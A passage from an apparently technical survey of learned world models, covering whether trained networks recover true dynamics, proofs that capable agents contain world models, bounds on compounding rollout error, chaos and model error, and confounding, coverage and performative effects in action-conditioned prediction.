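Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further, this time to output forces, and searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in every sample when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The network's poor force predictions show that its success with orbits was a bad reason to trust it on a closely related question, though they don't make its orbit predictions any less accurate.

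Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure depended heavily on how the earlier network received its data. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. They supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would do less damage. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use only the last two, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999).

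Two positions are enough in principle because their difference gives the velocity. For a short interval Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a,

where r here stands for the planet's position and a for its acceleration due to gravity. When the network could use 100 past positions, the readout of the force was worse, at about 0.9, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse came out at 0.998. It seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and continued along the curve.

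As in the belt example, a real network trained on the same records can learn a model based on forces or one based on curves. The curve-based model even had lower prediction error, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. But suppose a planner wants to know what happens if a spacecraft fires its engine. In the force equation, the thrust adds to a. An ellipse fitted to the whole past would mix points from before and after the burn, and could continue along an orbit that the craft has left. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to cope better with unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this. Their readouts also show only that the network contains information about forces, whereas Beckmann and colleagues intervened on their network to check that it used the information they found.

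### Videos of moving objects

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether more data and larger networks would give a model the right dynamics. They trained networks with 22 million to 310 million parameters on between 30,000 and 3 million simulated videos of balls rolling, colliding and falling, then compared the balls' speeds in the generated videos with the true ones. For a ball rolling steadily, with a size and speed inside the training range, the largest network trained on the most data had an average error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in a perfect video. Outside the training range the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, and neither more data nor a larger network reliably reduced it.

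The networks' mistakes suggest that they followed the most similar training example instead of a general rule, which Kang and colleagues describe as case-based behaviour. After training on fast balls, the networks tended to speed up slow ones. If the training videos also included mirror images, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction, apparently because the closest match was a fast ball going the other way. In all 1,400 tests, networks trained only on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square immediately after the frames they were given.

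The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, and kept ten combinations for testing. When training covered 6 combinations, people judged 67 percent of the generated videos of the test combinations physically abnormal. The figure fell to 18 percent with 30 combinations and 10 percent with 60. Each added combination brought 100,000 more training videos, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. However, quantity alone had done little to improve predictions for balls outside the training range.

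These were small networks trained from scratch on coloured shapes, but general video generators also had trouble with simple physics at the time. *PISA Experiments* (March 2025) tested a range of models on falling objects and reported that most of the generated videos got even the basic path of the fall wrong. More than a year later, *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse when several physical laws acted in sequence, each starting from the result of the one before. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

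The most encouraging recent evidence comes from puzzles. *ViDecide* (November 2026) describes video models trained on Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes up to three boxes onto marked squares, and tested on puzzles with four and five boxes. Models were also tested on larger boards than they had trained on in FlowFree, a game of joining coloured dots. Models that generate all frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generate one frame after another solved 32 to 51 percent, and further training raised this to 38 to 74 percent. The FlowFree solutions were longer than any training video, so copying the nearest example does not explain them well. But the models still failed on a quarter or more of the puzzles, and puzzles have exact rules that are easier to infer from pictures than friction or the ripeness of a plum.

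Building some structure into the model can also help. The simulator in *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) represents a scene explicitly in three dimensions. When its developers removed the ground from a scene, which had never happened in training, its rollouts stayed physically consistent, while an adapted video generator often left objects hanging in the air.

Even an ideal learner would have trouble predicting an outcome when the images lack the fact that decides it. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenes, whether a ball passes through a gap depends on a difference of about one pixel. Text prompts create the opposite problem when they describe the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a prompt mentions a falling apple, we can't tell whether the apple falls in the video because of learned dynamics or because of the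 words. Similarly, a developer who tests a robot model with the prompt "the robot places the plum in the crate" has included the outcome in the input.

### A proof that capable agents contain a model

All these experiments start with models that predict well and test whether they have the right dynamics. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start instead with agents that perform well. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, anyone who can query it can reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment.

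The theorem measures an agent's ability with two numbers. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals, achieved in order, that a goal may contain. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one: if δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to that depth with at least 90 percent of the highest probability that any agent could reach. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation, and P̂ the reconstructed one. Then

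|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The reconstruction offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the fruit robot is such an agent and we want to estimate its probability of success for a fast grip. We give it a goal that it can meet either by moving left and then having at most r successes in its next 20 fast grips, or by moving right and then having more than r. A capable agent chooses the likelier option. If the true success rate is 0.95, the chance of more than 18 successes is 74 percent, so at r = 18 the robot moves right. At r = 19, the chance of at most 19 successes is 64 percent, so it moves left. The switch at 19 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.95. We only need to see the first move each time, so the robot doesn't have to grip anything.

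The bound includes δ because an imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Each grip takes two sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so a goal with 20 grips has depth 41. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.95, the error is at most about 0.05 at that depth, and at most 0.016 with 200 grips, or depth 401. Longer goals can compensate for a much less competent agent. At depth 401, the error is below 0.05 even with δ = 0.9. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be reconstructed from an agent that is good only at producing immediate results.

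Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to environments they can't fully observe. Outcomes in the original theorem were already random, but the agent had to be deterministic and see the whole state. If n now counts the trials, such as grips, the new bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L/n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, with L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

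For the same 20 grips and δ = 0.1, this allows an error of about 0.14, nearly three times as much as before. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always achieve at least half of the best possible probability, and its choices would give no information about the dynamics.

The result for partly observed environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. It only has to judge which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without its choices revealing the underlying probabilities. Rewarding speed might also break the proof.

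### What the proof assumes

The theorem is consistent with the taxi results because it concerns agents that succeed at a wide range of long tasks. The taxi network predicts the next turn well, which is a much weaker achievement, but it isn't such an agent because its routes fail after a few detours.

The theorem's assumptions about the environment are also strict. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities must never change. An agent that deletes a file with no backup can't return to the earlier state, and a gripper's success rate changes as its rubber wears. The assumption about the agent is even harder to check. To know δ for the fruit robot, we would need to know how well it does on long tasks involving fast grips, and how well the best possible robot would do. We can't learn that from a hundred recorded fast grips, and anyone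 who could establish it would already have much of the evidence they wanted from the theorem.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke this assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, yet the reconstructed probabilities were accurate on average. That makes the method more promising in practice, but the average error can be low even when the error is large for the one step on which a plan depends.

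The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent plans with the model that others can reconstruct from its choices. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists but don't show how the agent uses it. In a system like DreamerV3, the policy could satisfy the theorem while the separate world model was wrong about fast grips. This could happen, for example, if the policy had later improved through practice on the real packing line.

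The bound is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. Suppose a fast grip jams the machine one time in a thousand. At depth 401 with δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.0024, more than twice the true rate. The model reconstructed from an agent that meets every condition of the theorem could therefore still give jams a probability of zero.

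## How errors grow from step to step of a rollout

A model that predicts single steps well can still be useless a hundred steps ahead. Developers test one-step predictions on recorded situations, but in a rollout every input after the first is the model's own output, so any error in one prediction carries into the next. The simulated situation may eventually resemble nothing in the training data, and the error measured on recorded situations is then a poor guide to the error in the next step. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, cites earlier experiments in which raw-pixel prediction models easily generated configurations that the real system could never produce.

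Errors also carry forward in text. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a false fact in a language-based world model's description of the situation. The fact kept affecting the rollout when the model fed each prediction into the next, but its effect faded when the model reasoned towards the distant state without using its own predicted states as inputs.

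### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published a bound on this kind of error in 2002, now called the simulation lemma. It limits the gap between the average return a policy really earns and the return the model predicts. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R, and the model has the right rewards and can be wrong only about what comes next. Suppose also that for every situation and action, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one is at most e. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If e is 0.01 and a jam really has a 3 percent chance, the model's probability for a jam must be between 2 and 4 percent.

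To derive the bound, start with a run of H steps in which the real world determines every transition. Let the model take over the last transition, then the last two, and so on until it has taken over all of them. Each swap moves at most a share e of the probability from some next situations to others. At worst, that share moves from situations with the highest possible remaining return to situations with the lowest. If n rewards are still to come, those two returns differ by at most nR, so the swap changes the expected return by at most e·n·R. One reward follows the last transition, two follow the one before it, and H − 1 follow the first. Adding up the swaps gives

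|J − Ĵ| ≤ e·R·(1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = e·R·H(H − 1)/2,

where J is the true expected return and Ĵ the predicted one.

If R = 1 and e = 0.01, the predicted return over 10 steps is off by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the limit is 49.5 out of 100. Over 200 steps, it is 199 out of 200, which barely restricts the error, because two returns between 0 and 200 can't differ by more than 200.

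### When the bound is loose and when it isn't

Part of the looseness is double counting. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a further share e of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability on which the model and the world still agree. At least a share 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)ᵗ remains after t steps. With R = 1, the error is then at most

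H − (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ)/e.

For the three horizons above, this gives 0.44, 36.6 and 113.4.

No smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions. For example, suppose a packing machine earns 1 for every step it runs. The model predicts that it will always run, but it actually has a 1 percent chance per step of jamming permanently. Over 200 steps, the model predicts a return of 200 and the true average is 86.6, so the error is 113.4, which equals the bound. The bound is therefore realistic when the model misses an irreversible event, which is the kind overseers worry about most.

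The same one-step error distorts the return far less when each step starts afresh. If one grip doesn't affect the next and the model overstates the success rate by 0.01, it overstates the return from 200 grips by only 2.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that a model can be as wrong as total variation distance allows and still predict the exact return of every policy. A model that got the colour of every crate wrong would be an example. They also give an exact formula for the error in predicted return. It adds up the one-step errors in the situations the policy actually visits, weighting each by how much it changes the predicted return from then on. But nobody knows in advance which situations those will be. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that instead uses the average error on the training data, plus a term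 for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

The lemma's assumption fails for many models because training only brings a single predicted state close to the recorded one. If the belt moves 30.0 cm and the model predicts 30.1, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, even though the error may be harmless. Jiang suggests this is a likely reason practitioners report much worse compounding than the theory predicts, because their models never had the small e that the theory requires. Jiang adds that a small distance between the predicted and real states is enough if similar situations have similar predicted returns.

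### Errors that multiply

For models like these, it makes more sense to measure errors as distances. Suppose that from any real situation the model's prediction is off by at most ε. Suppose also that when the model receives two situations a distance d apart, its predictions are at most L·d apart. L is called the model's Lipschitz constant. At each step, the existing error stretches by a factor of at most L and the model adds a new error of at most ε. If the sensors measured the starting situation with an error of δ, the error after H steps is at most

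Lᴴ·δ + ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

When L is greater than 1, the sum in brackets is close to Lᴴ/(L − 1) for long rollouts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this form and credits it to *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Suppose the start is known exactly, ε is a tenth of a millimetre and the rollout has 100 steps. With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 millimetre. With L = 1 it can reach 1 centimetre, and with L = 1.1 it can reach almost 14 metres. A plum rolling to the bottom of a bowl is an example of the first case, since it ends up in the same place from many starting points, while a plum balanced on the rim is an example of the last.

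Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, show that when the environment is a network, such as a set of software agents that call tools and one another, this factor is the product of a term for the network's wiring and a term for the model's learned weights. With 50 nodes, the wiring term is 2 if the nodes form a chain and 49 if every node is linked to every other, which gives an error more places to spread.

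Errors can grow faster when the model also has to predict the links. A wrong link sends the wrong information to a node, and the resulting error in the node leads to wrong links later. Suppose that each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 of its size at every step by itself, but also adds 0.2 of its size to the other kind. Under Song and Cai's formula, the combined factor is 1.1, so both errors grow.

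Song and Cai's experiments also show how loose such bounds can be. In networks with fixed links, the estimated limit on error growth per step ranged from a factor of 8.7 for the chain to 225 for the fully linked network. Even a factor of 8.7 would allow an error to grow about 10³⁰-fold in 32 steps. Yet the median squared error after 32 steps was 0.0005 or less in every type of network, and smallest in the fully linked one. When Song and Cai disturbed a node's state, the disturbance died away. Changing links were the main danger. In rollouts where links changed, models trained on changing links had about one-eleventh the error of models trained on fixed ones.

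### Chaos, the starting state and the model

The distance bound includes three reasons a long rollout can fail: the starting state may be wrong (δ), the model may be wrong (ε), and the dynamics may stretch small differences (L). A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state typically grow exponentially. Chaos only magnifies the other two errors. In a deterministic world, a perfect model with a perfect starting state would predict even a chaotic system exactly. Better sensors reduce δ and better training reduces ε, but an accurate model of a chaotic world has to reproduce the stretching.

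Engineers can partly tell these causes apart. They can run the model from several starting states, all consistent with the measurement, to see how much the uncertainty about the start matters according to the model. They can also repeat the rollout but give the model the true situation at every step, to see how much error comes from feeding predictions back. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a world model for small drones, divides the error of the ordinary rollout by the error of this second one and calls the result the compounding ratio. A value above 1 means that feeding predictions back has made the error larger.

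When the starting state is uncertain, a well-established remedy is to run the model from many possible starting states and report probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that no comparable remedy works when the model itself is slightly wrong.

Frigg and colleagues use the example of a pond of fish, where x is the number of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's fraction will be 4x(1 − x). The true law's predictions for a single week never differ from the forecaster's by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values consistent with one measurement and ran them forward under both laws. The true law gave useful probabilities throughout, even though chaos made any single forecast unreliable. The forecaster's probabilities were close to the true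 ones after two and four weeks. After eight weeks the two distributions hardly overlapped, so the forecaster was confidently expecting things that would not happen. This timing fits the exponential argument, because the forecaster's law doubles small differences in an average week, and seven doublings turn 0.005 into 0.64, which is most of the possible range.

When Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,048 starting distributions, the two laws agreed after eight weeks in only about a quarter of the cases, so the original result wasn't due to an unlucky start. Even the modest errors at four weeks led to large losses in a further simulation, where a casino used the model's probabilities to set odds on the pond's state four weeks ahead. The gamblers knew no more than the casino did, and each bet on outcomes within one band of probability. Most of the 2,048 simulated casinos, each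 starting with £1 million, went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none survived much beyond 40. In one example the casino stayed in business by treating every outcome as having at least a 20 percent chance, but the resulting numbers add up to more than 1, so they are no longer probabilities.

### How general is the fish pond?

Frigg and colleagues think that many nonlinear models have this problem. They appeal to structural stability, which roughly means that a small change to a system's equations changes its behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is structurally stable. They call their step from the mathematics to forecasts plausible rather than proved.

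Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that this step fails. In a chaotic system, nearly all neighbouring starting states quickly move far apart. But a system is structurally unstable if even one neighbouring set of equations behaves differently in kind, and the difference may be tiny or take a very long time to appear. Their example is the solar system, which they say is structurally unstable although astronomers predict it extremely well. They accept that model error sometimes matters most. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy arrived in 2012, a European weather model predicted that it would hit New York, while an American one predicted that it would go out to sea. The difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state. They conclude that people have to examine the evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022),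 in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and maintain that model error limits what a structurally unstable model can predict, even in principle.

Nabergall and colleagues seem right that a lack of structural stability doesn't tell us how soon a forecast will fail, or how badly. The pond example shows that a small model error can ruin probabilities, but not how often this happens. For a newly trained world model, though, both sides give much the same practical advice. Judging case by case requires evidence, and there is none until somebody compares the model's rollouts with real outcomes over the horizon in question. Running the model from many starting states doesn't provide that evidence because, as Bradley, Frigg and colleagues stress in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, every run uses the same wrong model. Weather forecasters have decades of comparisons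 with real outcomes, and robot developers have begun to make them.

### Remedies and their costs

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available remedies and judges that several are useful but none eliminates the problem.

The simplest way to limit this growth in error is to keep rollouts short. MBPO, the method in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), starts many rollouts from recorded situations, runs each for only a few steps and trains a policy on the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that as the number of steps k grows, the part of the error bound that comes from the model grows in proportion, while the part that comes from the difference between the new policy and the old one shrinks. If the model is accurate enough, the best k is greater than zero. But short rollouts stop long before the outcome, so a critic has to estimate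 the rest of the return, as in DreamerV3. An overseer who wants to know what happens at step 100 has no simulation of that step to examine. Short rollouts can also keep a policy from practising in unusual situations that take many steps to reach.

Another remedy is to train the model on longer stretches, which penalises it for errors several steps ahead. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares robot models by replaying 100 recorded actions in each. One earlier design's predictions began to drift badly around step 50 in several cases, and were severely corrupted by step 100 in all three of the longest tasks shown. A model trained with a new method, Hierarchical Forcing, stayed closer to the real images. Song and Cai also added a multi-step penalty and two others. Together, the penalties prevented the breakdown they saw in one standard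 network, but another standard network had a slightly lower 32-step error without any of them.

Multi-step training can also favor the wrong model. Jiang shows this for a method that replays recorded actions and checks only the predicted rewards. To illustrate with fruit, suppose a robot handles plums and oranges that arrive at random in equal numbers. Only a slow grip works for plums, and only a fast grip works for oranges. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The records contain both grips equally often for both fruits. The true model draws a fruit at random and is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 1/2. A false model with a single kind of fruit that gives a reward of 1/2 for either grip has an error of only 1/4. Training therefore selects the false model even with unlimited data. A planner using that model would predict success half the time, although a robot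 that looked at each fruit first could succeed every time.

A model can also skip the intermediate steps. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that takes a starting state and a sequence of actions and directly predicts the state after the last action. The sequence can be any length up to a fixed maximum, and a longer rollout has to restart from a predicted state. If the maximum is eight, a rollout of 1,000 steps restarts about 124 times, compared with 999 for a one-step model. Roughly, the paper's error bound improves on the one-step bound when the error of a direct jump is smaller than the sum of the one-step errors over the same number of steps.

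Lin and colleagues tested this on 12 sets of records from simulated walking, running and hopping robots. A policy trained with an older method, MOPO, averaged 70.3 with short rollouts but only 36.5 with rollouts of the full 1,000 steps. With full-length rollouts in ADM-v2, the average was 87.6, compared with 83.7 for the best short-rollout method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast between a model that generates a whole sequence of states at once and comparable one-step models, whose policies got clearly worse as the simulated horizon rose from one step to five.

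Direct prediction needs records of whole sequences of actions. With two grip speeds, there are 256 possible sequences of eight grips, and the training data may contain few of them. Direct prediction also doesn't remove feedback entirely, because a policy has to choose each simulated action based on a predicted state, and a wrong state can still lead to an action that the policy wouldn't take in reality.

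Replanning after each real observation limits the error by replacing the simulated state with a measured one before the error has had time to grow. In the example with L = 1.1, a perfect observation every five steps would keep the error below about 0.6 millimetres, compared with almost 14 metres after 100 steps without one. But whether the first action is good may depend on something that happens much later, and judging it then still takes a long rollout or a critic. Zhu and colleagues note that replanning also changes what the agent will do after the first action. An overseer who approved the original plan because of its rollout may therefore have approved actions that the agent will never carry out. The next observation also comes too late to help if the first action deletes the only copy of a file.

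## Predicting the effects of actions the data rarely contain

A world model learns what followed an action when somebody had a reason to take it, but planning requires predicting what will follow if the planner takes the same action for a different reason, or in a situation where nobody took it before. Short rollouts and frequent replanning limit how far an error can grow, but they don't fix this mismatch, which can make even the model's first prediction wrong.

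### Why the fast grips did so well

The fruit robot's records contain 100 fast grips, 95 of them successful. Suppose that human operators chose the speed of every recorded grip, and that they gripped fast only when the fruit was dry. The camera can't see whether fruit is wet, so nothing in the records reveals this habit. Fast grips succeed 95 percent of the time on dry fruit and 45 percent of the time on wet fruit, and half of all fruit is wet. A robot that grips everything fast will therefore succeed

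0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70

of the time, not 0.95. If slow grips succeed 90 percent of the time on wet and dry fruit alike, the planner's switch to fast gripping triples the failures, from one in ten to three in ten. The rollouts gave a 60 percent chance of filling a crate of ten without a failure. The real chance is about 3 percent, if each fruit is wet or dry independently of the others.

Statisticians call wetness a confounder here, because it affected both the operators' choice and the result. Judea Pearl's notation separates the two quantities that the planner has mixed up. P(success | fast) is the success rate among recorded fast grips, and P(success | do(fast)) is the rate that would follow if somebody set the speed to fast whatever the fruit was like. With w for wet or dry,

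P(success | fast) = Σ P(success | fast, w) · P(w | fast),
P(success | do(fast)) = Σ P(success | fast, w) · P(w),

where each sum runs over both values of w. Only the last factor differs. None of the fruit in the recorded fast grips was wet, but half the fruit on the packing line is.

Neither a held-out test nor more records from the same operators can reveal the mistake, because all their fast grips were of dry fruit.

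### When the records give the right answer

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) states three conditions under which the two quantities are equal. Consistency requires the recorded result to be the one the action would produce, so a "fast grip" must be the same movement whether an operator or the planner orders it. Exchangeability requires that, among cases with the same model input, the choice of action carries no further information about how each action would turn out. Positivity requires the records to contain every action under consideration in every situation under consideration.

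These conditions can hold even when some facts are hidden from the model. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that a model that lacks information about the physical state can still predict the effects of actions correctly, provided that its input includes everything that influenced the choice of action. In the example, the predictions are wrong because the operators used moisture to choose the speed, and the model's input doesn't include moisture. If they had tossed a coin instead, about half the fast grips would have been of wet fruit and about 70 percent of all fast grips would have succeeded. The model would then have been right on average without detecting moisture.

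Recording what the operators knew, for instance with a moisture sensor, would restore exchangeability. But it would also show that positivity fails, because the records contain no fast grips of wet fruit. Without further assumptions, the success rate of always gripping fast could be anywhere from 47.5 percent, if every wet fruit slips, to 97.5 percent, if none does. The 90 percent success rate for slow grips is within that range, so we can't tell from the records which speed is better.

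Yu uses very small examples to prove that hidden causes and missing actions are separate problems. In one, a demonstrator sees a coin toss and presses the right button for heads and the left button for tails. In one world the right button turns on a light, and in another the coin landing heads does. Both worlds produce the same records, because the light comes on exactly when the demonstrator presses the right button. But someone who presses it without seeing the coin will get light every time in the first world and half the time in the second.

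If one button always pays 50 pence and another, which nobody has pressed, either always pays a pound or always pays nothing, past records can't show which is better. Any rule that chooses from those records alone will, in at least one of the two cases, average at least 25 pence less per press than the better button. Pressing the untried button once shows which is better and removes the loss from later choices.

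Real grips are noisier, so the robot would need more than one trial. Suppose it makes 20 fast grips on fruit picked at random. If the true success rate is 70 percent, at least four grips will fail about 89 percent of the time. If the rate is 95 percent, at least four will fail less than 2 percent of the time. The fruit must be picked at random because operators who choose it themselves may choose dry fruit again. Yang and colleagues also mention proxies, recorded variables that carry some information about the hidden one, such as room humidity. Using proxies requires its own assumptions.

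Yang and colleagues show that even exact success rates for both speeds determine the average effect of switching actions but not how often the switch does harm. If slow grips succeed 90 percent of the time and fast grips 70 percent, between 20 and 30 percent of all fruit would be safe in a slow grip but lost in a fast one. The figure is 20 percent if fast grips never save a fruit that a slow grip would drop, and 30 percent if they save every such fruit. Nobody can grip the same fruit both ways from the same start, so narrowing this range requires assumptions about what the two attempts have in common.

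### Models that take their own actions as evidence

Hidden facts can also lead to wrong predictions when a model's input includes its own earlier actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that opening either box leads to a prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It treats its random choice as if it had been made with the expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

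The mistake can grow with repetition. Another of their examples has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model trained on this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That should count against machine 3, because the best machine loses only a third as often as the others. But the expert would have been six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. A model that counts its own choice as evidence multiplies the two factors, 6 × 1/3 = 2, so each losing play doubles the model's odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best.

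Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 plays with this error, and in two of them the model settled on a wrong machine. The correct calculation treats the model's own plays as interventions, so the model leaves out the factor of six and learns only from the payouts. In all three runs with that calculation, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

A rollout for a software agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose engineers delete a folder only after checking, outside the recorded session, that a backup exists. A language model trained on their sessions would learn that deleted folders can usually be restored. When a planner simulates deleting a folder that has no backup, the deletion raises the model's probability that a backup exists, so a later simulated restore may succeed.

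This doesn't happen if the model's input reveals the hidden fact, for example through a listing of the backups. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains for that reason. If the fact stays hidden, more recordings of experts don't help, because it influenced the experts' choices in all of them. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training, showing it what really follows, and having an expert who knows the hidden fact say what they would have done at each point. They describe doing this from a fixed set of recordings as an open problem.

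### When people react to the prediction

Predictions can also change the outcomes they describe. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the modern theory of such effects. For example, a site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road draws drivers to that road.

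Suppose thousands of cars plan their routes with the same world model, trained on traffic from before any car used it. In those records, the delay at a certain bridge averaged 30 minutes. Now that the cars act on the prediction, a predicted delay of ŷ minutes leads to a real delay of

y = 36 − 0.5ŷ.

The model predicts a 30-minute delay, so many cars avoid the bridge and the delay is 21 minutes. Engineers retrain the model on the new data, it predicts 21 minutes, and the delay rises to 25.5. Further rounds give delays of 23.25 and then about 24.4 minutes, and they approach 24, where the prediction and the result agree. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a prediction always exists if the outcome is bounded and changes continuously with the prediction.

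Retraining doesn't always lead to a prediction that comes true. If drivers react three times as strongly, the delay is 36 − 1.5ŷ, or zero when that is negative. A prediction of 14.4 minutes would come true, but retraining doesn't reach it from a prediction of 30. That prediction keeps so many drivers off the bridge that there is no delay, so the retrained model predicts none, and the next day's delay is 36 minutes. The predictions then alternate between 0 and 36 forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that retraining is guaranteed to converge only if the reaction is weak enough and other conditions hold.

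Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a prediction did good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events, but finds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same danger. For example, if a hospital withholds treatment from patients who are predicted to die, their deaths will confirm the prediction, even if treatment would have saved them. Comparing predictions with outcomes after deployment can't expose this harm, so somebody has to vary the treatment independently of the prediction.

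*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention, which makes it comparable to setting the grip speed. Records from before deployment contain no examples of that intervention, so they can't show how people will react to it.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar situations

The missing fast grips of wet fruit are a gap in coverage. Coverage is how often the training data contain the situations and actions that a prediction is about. Robot data have many such gaps, because people who demonstrate a task usually do it properly. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing datasets as heavily biased towards successes, with few failures or movements that miss their target.

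*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on expert data can teach a model to disregard the action it receives. If experts always do the same thing in a given situation, the model can predict what comes next from the situation alone. In Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target, the recorded agent typically heads for the block when far from it. Nam and colleagues kept the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's goal left little choice of action. A planner that compares two actions there may receive nearly the same rollout for both.

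Tests of image quality don't detect the problem. *MiraBench* (2026) points out that a model that habitually shows success can score as well on them as one that follows its instructions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tested models on a wider range of actions than experts take. Models trained on experts' actions did worse on the unfamiliar ones, sometimes showing a different movement from the one commanded.

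Nam and colleagues also built eight new tasks in which each position and each action was familiar but their combinations were rare in the training data. To rule out faulty vision as the only cause of errors, they gave some models the exact positions of objects instead of images. In tasks that required contact with an object, these models' prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In tasks that required only free movement, the errors grew far less, and planning succeeded at least as often as before. This is probably because the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the block, while moving left through empty space has the same effect wherever the block is, so the model can learn it in one place and use it in another.

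The data therefore don't always need to cover every combination. Ten yes-or-no facts about a fruit and two grip speeds make 2,048 combinations, and the robot has fewer records than that. If success depends only on speed and wetness, four combinations are enough, provided the model has learned that the other nine facts make no difference. Nam and colleagues formalize this favourable case. They consider it an open question when recorded data are enough to identify such rules.

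### Hallucination where data are thin

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) examines coverage on a larger scale. Hansen and Wang call a rollout a hallucination when it looks fluent but departs from what would really happen. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. The recorded behaviour ranges from expert play to random actions. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

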